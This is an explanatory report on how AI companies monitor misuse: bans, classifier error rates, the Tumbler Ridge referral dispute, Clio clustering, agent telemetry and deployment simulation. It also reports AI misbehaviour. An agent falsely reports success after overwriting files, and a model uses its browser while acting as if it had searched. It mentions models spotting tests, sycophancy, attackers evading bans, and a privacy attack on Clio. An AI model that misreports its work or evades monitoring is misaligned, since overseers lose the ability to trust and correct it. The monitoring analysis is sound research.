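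Stolen API keys cause the opposite problem. An API key is a secret code that identifies the paying customer, so a thief's requests appear under an innocent company's name, and blocking the key cuts off that company as well as the thief. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, and blended the requests in with the owners' normal traffic.

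Bans did not stop the extraction. By September, Anthropic had described campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the three from February. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts before acting, instead of banning them one by one. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity.

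### A million false alarms

A very accurate classifier can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags, because harmful requests are rare. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a developer handles a billion requests and one in a million is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful requests. A classifier catches 99% of them, so it flags 990 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests:

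0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. A person who spent a minute on each flag would need more than eight years of full-time work to review them all. If the developer automatically blocked every flagged request, it would block about a million harmless ones.

Catching the last 10 harmful requests would barely change this ratio. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, because about one flag in a hundred would then be correct. But developers usually reduce false alarms by making a classifier less sensitive, so it also misses more real cases.

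The developer could also count flags by account. Suppose the billion requests come from 10 million accounts that send 100 each, and just ten accounts send all the harmful ones. Each of those ten would get about 99 flags, while a typical innocent account would get none. If the developer reviewed only accounts with at least five flags, it would expect to find all ten attackers and, on average, less than one innocent customer.

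This works so well only because false flags in the example are scattered at random. A security consultant who tests clients' networks for a living might set off the classifier every day. Attackers can also spread their 1,000 requests over 1,000 accounts. Most of those accounts would then have a single flag, but about 950,000 innocent accounts would have at least one too. The developer would have to work out which accounts belonged together, which is why shared payment cards and coordinated timing are such valuable evidence.

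### What 11.4 million bans do not measure

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts. Users appealed about 3.5% of the bans (398,000), and Anthropic overturned a little over one in ten of those (42,000).

Fewer than 0.4% of the bans were overturned, but some of the others may also have been mistaken. Many people who are banned by mistake won't appeal, especially if they can open another account or switch to a different chatbot. Some appeals may also have been undecided when the period ended.

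Anthropic's 11.4 million bans include those for breaking its terms of service or using Claude in a country where it is not available, as well as those for hacking. One person can also account for many bans. For example, a single producer of fake political news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

None of these figures shows how much misuse Anthropic missed. If it banned 90,000 accounts for serious harm, for example, it could have caught 90% of 100,000 such accounts or 9% of a million. A rise in bans is also ambiguous, because it could come from more misuse, better detection or the same people signing up again.

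Misses are hard to measure directly. In the illustrative example, the classifier missed 10 harmful requests in a billion, so reviewers would have to read about 100 million unflagged requests to expect to find one. A developer could instead run its own mock attacks and count how many its systems detect, but this would test only the kinds of attack its staff had thought of.

A developer could also search where misuse is more likely. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. Such a search can find misuse that classifiers missed, as long as the company still has the text, but it can't be used to estimate how common misuse is among other users.

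Anthropic found the operations in Kenya and the Central African Republic after tips from outsiders, and does not mention having flagged either one earlier. Its systems had probably missed both, and nobody knows how many similar operations no outsider has noticed.

### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI's latest threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), describes one Russian and one Iranian propaganda campaign. The Russians ran a fake research organisation in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Iranians placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

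OpenAI saw only part of the Russian campaign. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the propaganda itself. These reports are good evidence of what the operators were trying to do, but weaker evidence of what the campaign achieved, since people writing to their boss have a reason to exaggerate.

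OpenAI sometimes says how an investigation began. Its August 2026 report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, describes one that began with a set of AI-generated social media posts. These led investigators to a much larger operation built around a supposed community of experts in Israel.

Google's latest report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026), describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems made up of several agents. Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion two months earlier. Google also covers the misuse of AI tools that it does not make, so some of its evidence must come from outside Gemini's logs. This makes the two companies' agreement more convincing than if each had studied only its own users.

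The published cases are weak evidence of who uses which model, because each company chooses what to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. The latest reports therefore don't show that propagandists prefer ChatGPT or that hackers prefer Gemini. OpenAI has also banned accounts that criminals in Cambodia used for romance and investment scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

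OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers can also divide their work among several companies' models. The virus researchers' platform, for instance, sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. Attackers can also run a downloaded model, which sends nothing back to its developer. A company that bans a user may therefore no longer see an operation that continues elsewhere.

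Sharing information can partly make up for this. OpenAI's tip about Kenya concerned people who had returned to its platform after earlier enforcement. The tip led Anthropic to an account producing batches of exactly 50 political posts. OpenAI also gave the authorities information about both of its October cases, according to Bot Mutiny.

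## A flagged account that was not reported to police: Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Employees read the conversations and closed the account, but the company did not tell the police. Eight months later the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. The dispute since then has been about escalation, or passing a flag to someone inside or outside the company who has the authority to act.

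### From the flag to the shooting

The Wall Street Journal first reported after the shooting that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Standard, citing the Journal, reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do and that some thought the danger was real.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, human reviewers decided that the user had broken the rules but that the case did not meet the threshold for referral to the police.

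Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users did not detect. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The ban had therefore ended her conversations on the first account, but it had also separated her later ones from the record that made them alarming.

On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after the attack.

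Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. The RCMP knew Van Rootselaar from several mental health calls, the latest in spring 2025, so officers could have combined OpenAI's information with their own. But they had seized guns from the family within the previous two years and returned them to their lawful owner. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with helping her plan the attack. The messages they cite about preparations begin in November 2025, five months after the ban, so the clearest evidence of a plan may not have existed in June.

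### "Credible and imminent"

A referral threshold is the amount of evidence a company requires before it reports a user to the police. OpenAI has described its 2025 threshold in several ways. In a post that year, it wrote that it might refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". After the shooting, OpenAI told reporters that the account had not shown a "credible or imminent plan", according to The Standard. O'Leary's letter uses the phrase "credible and imminent planning".

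Reviewers should report a believable plan for an attack next year if the rule joins its two conditions with "or", but not if it joins them with "and". An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so the stricter "and" rule could have kept reviewers from reporting Van Rootselaar even if they had believed she meant everything she wrote.

OpenAI still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, but it has made the criteria more flexible. A user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today, but that judgement was made with the outcome known. A better test would give reviewers a batch of old cases that included this one, without telling them what happened afterwards, and count how many other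 people they would also report.

It is also unclear when the rule changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date and did not get one. By O'Leary's account, the June file would have qualified under the new criteria. If they were in force by January 2026, OpenAI could still have reported it before the shooting, but only if someone had reopened the file. Solomon said that OpenAI had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new standards. The company had not specifically confirmed this when BetaKit published *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

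### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court in April 2026. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat "against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September plaintiffs also allege that the company's global affairs team, which is led by Chris Lehane and responsible for public relations, overruled the investigators.

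One of the September plaintiffs makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which in legal usage means that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision, and denied that public relations had played any part. In the remarks Bond quoted, Kwon did not address whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

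OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged the account, had people review it, banned it and decided not to refer it to police, and that there was a second account. Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. The recommendation, the decision to overrule it and the motive remain allegations.

British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit on September 21. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, noted that the suit's claims were all untested and that no court had ever applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company. The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October, OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

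The dispute now also covers ChatGPT's answers. In September 2026, The Canadian Press reported on an article about Van Rootselaar's chats, in which ChatGPT allegedly gave her a vivid description of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If that is accurate, the model misbehaved while she was misusing it, and a police referral would not correct the model's behavior. On October 30, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and that it planned to let the model end conversations in which someone fixates on violence.

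### What a lower threshold costs

The case for a low threshold starts from the fact that a missed attack is so much worse than a mistaken report. Let p be the probability that a flagged person will attack someone. B is the harm that a report would prevent, on average, if the person is dangerous, and C is the harm it would do if the person is not. Reporting does more good than harm when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

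If B is 1,000 times as large as C, the company should report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack. Among people at that threshold, 999 in 1,000 would be harmless.

B also depends on how many reports the police receive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict threshold produces 200 reports in three months and catches four of ten future attackers, while a looser one produces 5,000 reports and catches eight. That is one more attacker for every 1,200 extra reports. At five hours each, the extra reports would take 24,000 hours, or about 50 officers working full time for the three months. Without those officers, the police would have to look at each report more briefly, and might miss one of the four attackers they would have stopped under the strict threshold.

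Reporting flagged accounts to the police would also harm some people who pose no threat. They might include a novelist, a teenager making a bad joke, or someone frightened by violent thoughts they don't want to have. The police would receive a private conversation and might turn up at the person's home, which could be dangerous for somebody in a mental health crisis.

The third harm is to people who are never reported. Al-Sibai described users' anger in 2025 when they learned that OpenAI scanned their chats and might pass some to the police. People who fear being reported may stop confiding in ChatGPT or switch to a downloaded model. OpenAI would then get no warning, and ChatGPT could not calm them down or point them to help. In the invented example, if half of the future attackers stopped writing about their plans, the looser threshold would catch about four of the ten, no more than the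 strict one did before. How strongly real users would react is unknown.

### Who should set the threshold

Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs the nonprofit Maiden Labs. He thinks Tumbler Ridge shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He told Bond that the only people who examine the companies' safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to make AI companies accountable by changing the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The Next Web (2026) noted that when Altman apologised, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they identify, and that OpenAI's changes were all voluntary.

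OpenAI has argued for restraint in reporting users to police. Even in her letter after the shooting, O'Leary stressed the privacy of the "vast majority" who use ChatGPT responsibly, and called referrals "complex, challenging decisions". Kwon has also said his teams try to identify warning signs of violence while protecting users' privacy.

Privacy is a stronger argument against reading more conversations than against reporting ones that staff have already read, as OpenAI's staff had read Van Rootselaar's. But telling the police is a much bigger step than closing an account, because police can search homes and make arrests.

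Marple's argument is mainly about who decides, and a law could set a strict or loose threshold for reporting. The penalties would matter as much as the wording. If a company were penalized for every attack it failed to report but not for mistaken reports, its lawyers would probably advise it to report almost everything. A law could reduce that pressure by protecting companies that follow a defined procedure, including when they decide not to report.

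### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) objects that the company gave no baseline, so nobody can tell whether the new criteria increased the number. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the company gave no breakdown of the referrals.

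ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, so 200 referrals is roughly one for every 4.5 million users. To judge whether that is too many or too few, outsiders would need to know how many accounts the reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found useful.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, but gives no number for violence referrals. Regular reports on violence are due to begin in early 2027. Software can often recognise a known abuse image by matching it against a database, but a reviewer who reads about a shooting has to work out what the writer intends.

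### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their law firm, Edelson PC, also represents the Tumbler Ridge victims. The firm's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* summarises the central allegation that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and no meaningful intervention followed.

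If that is true, the flags failed at an earlier stage than in Van Rootselaar's case. OpenAI's staff read her conversations and banned her, while the Raine family's complaint describes automatic flags that led to no effective action. A threshold for reporting users to police would not have helped Adam. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

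OpenAI has since added ways to alert people other than the police. Under the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, a parent can link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may notify the parent if its software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The parent cannot read the conversations. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI also promised a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact. A mistaken message to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken police visit, so C is smaller and the threshold can be lower, except when the teenager's distress is about the parent.

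A California court has combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which does not list them. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court. In May 2026, Edelson PC (2026) described the lawsuits against OpenAI as still pending, with judges working through preliminary legal questions. The claim about Adam's flags is therefore still an allegation.

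### A million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *OpenAI Data Shows 560,000 ChatGPT Users Flag Signs of Psychosis Every Week* (Vaswani) puts the second group at about 560,000 people. That implies about 800 million weekly users, and so about 1.2 million people in the first group. OpenAI's February 2026 update gave a higher user count but no new rates. At the old rates, the two groups would number at least 1.35 million and 630,000.

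These are estimates of what appears in conversations, not diagnoses. They are also very sensitive to small errors. If 0.07% of users really showed signs of psychosis, and software found all of them but also wrongly labelled 0.05% of everyone else, the measured rate would be about 0.12%.

A company can correct for such errors without learning which individuals are in danger. Suppose software labels 1,000 users as possibly suicidal, and clinicians check a random 100 of them and agree with 60 of the labels. The company can estimate that about 600 of the 1,000 labels are right, but it doesn't know which of the 900 unchecked users were labeled correctly.

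Even a correct label covers people in different situations. One person may have written about a plan they abandoned years ago, while another may have the means within reach now. OpenAI can use the overall rate to decide how much effort to put into ChatGPT's responses to distress, or how many reviewers to hire. But a reviewer needs to read what a person wrote before deciding whether to call their parent.

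## Studying usage without reading conversations: Clio and agent telemetry

OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning because it had decided beforehand to look for those signs. Developers also want to learn about uses and faults they haven't thought to look for. There are far too many conversations for staff to read, and many contain things people would not want a stranger to see. In December 2024 Anthropic published a method in which Claude reads the conversations and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them. It called the system Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

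### From a conversation to a named cluster

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that takes a random sample of conversations and extracts several attributes, or facets, from each one. Ordinary software can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model is instructed to write at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For the bookkeeper's job, it might write "The user asked for help matching invoices against bank payments."

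Another model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a position on a map. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions. An algorithm called k-means sorts the positions into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

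Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, and μ(i) is the centre of its cluster. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, including conversations that resemble nothing else in the sample.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a title of up to ten words, such as "Roleplay as Dungeon Master for tabletop RPG adventures". It gets 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest from outside, so it can tell what sets the cluster apart.

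A run can produce thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It divides the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to its best category and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats this until an analyst can start from a few dozen headings. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, nearly all of it for the first summaries.

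Clio tries to remove private information at four points:

- The model that summarises a conversation leaves out identifying details.
- Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Without the rule about accounts, one person with hundreds of chats about a divorce could form a cluster alone.
- The model that names a cluster also has instructions to omit private information.
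- A final model rates each description from 1 (could identify a person or small group) to 5 (contains nothing identifying), and Clio removes those that fail.

### How accurate the clusters were

Anthropic's staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in summaries of long conversations, where the model had left out some of the subjects discussed. They also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

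Small errors at each step could still add up over a whole run. To test for this, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 fake conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Given the list of topics, Clio put 94% of the conversations under the right one, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was above 92% in every language.

On a similar set of fake conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing harmful conversations, which made the test material worse. They may well be right, but safety teams most need to sort harmful conversations correctly.

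Anthropic tested the privacy protections on 5,000 real conversations, again using a model to rate the text. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The rating model had scored 98% on a difficult test set, so it probably missed little. But 5,000 conversations produce few clusters. If there were 50, finding no leaks would still be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6% of descriptions.

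### What the classifiers had missed

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it keeps the small clusters, skips the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised employees trace results back to accounts.

One of these runs produced a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used an identical, complicated prompt. Some of these operations used wording that a search for matching text would have missed. Clio found them without anyone first suspecting a particular account.

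Clio can also show where classifiers go wrong. Anthropic had Claude score 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, Anthropic found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged many requests for help with a résumé, possibly because résumés are full of personal details. The classifiers had also flagged harmless programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons.

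The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbade. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes", though some of the rest may have been harmless.

The comparison treats Claude's scores as correct. Those scores correlated fairly well with human judgements (0.84 on 200 conversations), but the comparison would not reveal a kind of harm that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

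### Ten conversations in a million

If a model does something harmful in one of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million should contain about ten cases. Clio discards clusters below a minimum size, which Tamkin and colleagues do not give. They also keep the number of clusters secret, because abusers could use it to work out how much they could do without forming a cluster of their own. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of Clio's privacy, mentions 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. With that minimum, Clio would discard a cluster made up of the ten cases.

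A bigger sample would help. Five million conversations should contain about 50 cases and would cost only about $2,400 to process at 2024 prices. But the number of cases would vary by chance, so nearly half of such samples would contain fewer than 50.

The ten cases might not form a cluster anyway. If Clio groups conversations by what the user asked for, it will tend to put people who want the same forbidden thing together, which helps find misuse. But a fault in the model can appear in any kind of task. An agent that overwrites protected files might do it to a bookkeeper's invoices, a couple's wedding guest list and a student's essay. Clio would put these in three different clusters, with titles that describe the tasks accurately but give no sign of the fault.

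Even if all ten landed in the same cluster of 1,000, the 50 summaries used for naming would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. The naming model is also instructed to describe most of the summaries, not just one or two. Dropping the minimum size, as Anthropic does for safety runs, would not solve either problem.

After an outside privacy audit in 2026, Anthropic said it planned to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster in future studies. A higher minimum would better protect users who do unusual things with Claude, but it would also make unusual behaviour by Claude harder to find.

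A developer that knows what it is looking for can avoid the minimum by asking a direct question about every conversation and counting the answers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.51% were about elections or voting and about 0.002% contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules.

If that percentage applies to the whole sample, it amounts to five conversations. Such a small count is unreliable, since chance could produce five cases from a true average of anywhere from about two to twelve. As with OpenAI's mental health estimates, labelling errors could matter even more, because one wrong label in every 50,000 conversations would produce five cases. The result is still good evidence that these requests were rare on Claude's consumer app that week, but such figures would make it hard to tell whether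 they had doubled a month later.

### Asking about the model's behaviour

Anthropic has since used the method to study more than chat topics. One analysis covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies: a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude and how those feelings relate to Claude's behavior. According to Anthropic's summary of the early results, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. They pushed back more when it refused or disagreed, and became more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric.

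It is hard to say what caused what. A refusal probably comes before the complaint about it, but a cheerful user may bring out a warm reply. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation. If it tends to judge both sides as pleasant when the exchange seems pleasant overall, the results will show a link between Claude's warmth and the user's mood even where there is little connection.

Questions about behaviour are harder for Clio than questions about topics, and the accuracy figures from 2024 do not cover them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question asks for one. Claude may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", or a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". A developer worried about a repeat of GPT-4o's sycophancy could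 therefore easily mistake ordinary conversations for evidence of it.

Anthropic advises researchers to let Claude answer that there is nothing to report. It also advises them not to use the open-ended clusters to estimate how common a harm is. Two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters.

A badly worded question is hard to spot when nobody can read the conversations behind the answers. Anthropic had the outside groups test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to publication. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

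The company says it uses what it learns about how people use Claude to change Claude's behaviour, write new evaluations and improve its products. It also passes aggregated evidence of rule-breaking to its safety staff.

### What a tool call shows

An agent makes a tool call each time it runs a command, edits a file or sends an email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API and used Claude to rate them for risk and independence. About 80% seemed to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

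Claude had to judge these things from fragments, because Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong to the same session. In *TraceDance* (2026), a paper about building tests from records of real agents, Claude Code sessions averaged 52 tool calls, and those of another agent, OpenClaw, averaged 22. If agents on the API are similar, each call in Anthropic's sample was one step out of dozens.

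In the bookkeeper's invoice case, the sample might include the command that did the damage, perhaps with her instruction in the surrounding text. But it could not include the agent's false report of success as a separate item, because that report was a message, not a tool call.

Anthropic also cannot see everything that happens inside a customer's product. An agent that appears to issue refunds without supervision may be drafting them for a manager whose approval Anthropic would not see. Anthropic cannot see what happens after an agent acts, either. It found agents ordering cryptocurrency trades but could not determine whether the trades went through. Some of the riskiest calls seemed to involve stealing data, and Anthropic believes many of those were tests.

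A developer may not even be able to tell who gave an instruction, because the software that runs an agent often sends the model reminders and scheduled prompts in the format normally used for the user's messages. In the sessions that *TraceDance* covers, people wrote about 75% of the messages in this format in Claude Code but only 31% in OpenClaw. A developer that assumed the user wrote all of them could blame a person for an instruction that came from the software.

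Sampling individual calls also gives long sessions more weight. A session with 50 calls is 50 times as likely to be sampled as a session with one. This partly explains why software engineering, in which agents edit files repeatedly, made up nearly half of the calls.

Anthropic has a much better view of Claude Code, because it makes the product and can follow a session from start to finish. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns got longer between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

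Whole sessions also show when people interrupt the agent, which is a kind of complaint that doesn't require written feedback. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude judged that 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and that in another 32% people supplied missing technical context or corrections.

This signal depends on somebody watching, because a user who steps away while the agent works will not interrupt it, whatever it does. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Most people who use Claude Code are writing software, so its sessions are a poor guide to agents that handle refunds or medical records.

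### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Clio and the agent study describe models that people are already using. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), uses stored conversations to study a model before its release. The researchers take a real conversation with an older model, remove identifying information, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next response. The researchers search many of these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of known kinds. If the model is released, they make the same counts on real traffic and compare the two to see how accurate their forecast was.

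They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the forecasts for three releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model came out.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance. Across all categories, including some the usual test does not cover, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

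The simulation did less well against the simpler method of assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. In many categories the new model misbehaved about as often as the old one, so assuming no change was already fairly accurate. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in 8. It is still worth running because a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change.

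The largest error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, which OpenAI may be able to fix. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

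Calculator hacking was also the method's best success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that searching simulated responses would have revealed it before release. But this was one fairly common fault, detected in hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would catch rarer ones.

The simulation seems to solve much of the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

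Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model make up plausible replies to the tool calls, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 12% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator more resources, including the code as it was at the time, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

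The ChatGPT forecasts left out business customers, the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so OpenAI could learn very little from them about the invoice job. The method can also miss rare events, much as Clio can. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### What outsiders have to work with

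Independent researchers could also use Deployment Simulation if they had access to real conversations, but OpenAI acknowledges that they generally do not. Because these conversations are private, the best evidence about how models behave is often available only to the companies that make them.

Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute, replaying 100,000 of its conversations with each of three newer models. The original conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and were with much older models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. Such forecasts are useful to someone with no other data, but the test covered only chat, and there is no evidence yet that public data would work as well for agents.

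Anthropic has made a similar complaint about the concentration of usage data. It notes that outsiders can read AI companies' published analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, or use public collections that may not reflect how most people use AI. In a project with Stanford, Oxford and METR, Anthropic gave each group results from about 250,000 conversations and published the same results. The groups were free to publish findings that Anthropic did not like.

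They still depended on Anthropic for nearly everything. The company chose partners it already knew, ran the analyses on its own servers, and reviewed every cluster before sharing it. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly to protect privacy or to avoid revealing how people had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why each time. These precautions are reasonable, but an outsider who suspected that Claude had mislabelled a conversation could not open it to check. The studies also did not cover the API or business customers.

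### Whether summarising is still inspection

Someone who would not want an Anthropic employee to read their chats may not want Claude to read them for Anthropic either. Tamkin and colleagues expected some users to find Clio invasive. Anthropic replies that its employees have no access to the raw conversations in these studies, and that each finding must represent a variety of users.

These protections should reassure someone who fears that an employee will read about their illness, but they do less for someone who objects to the company learning from private conversations at all. Anthropic can also change the protections, and it turns some of them off when it looks for misuse. Users can't tell whether the run that included their conversation had all of them on.

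The protections can also fail. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using made-up medical chats mixed with real chats from WildChat. Their attacker could add conversations to the data and knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom. In up to 65% of cases, the attacker could extract the patient's medical history from the cluster descriptions, and was almost never wrong. The model meant to catch private information missed major leaks.

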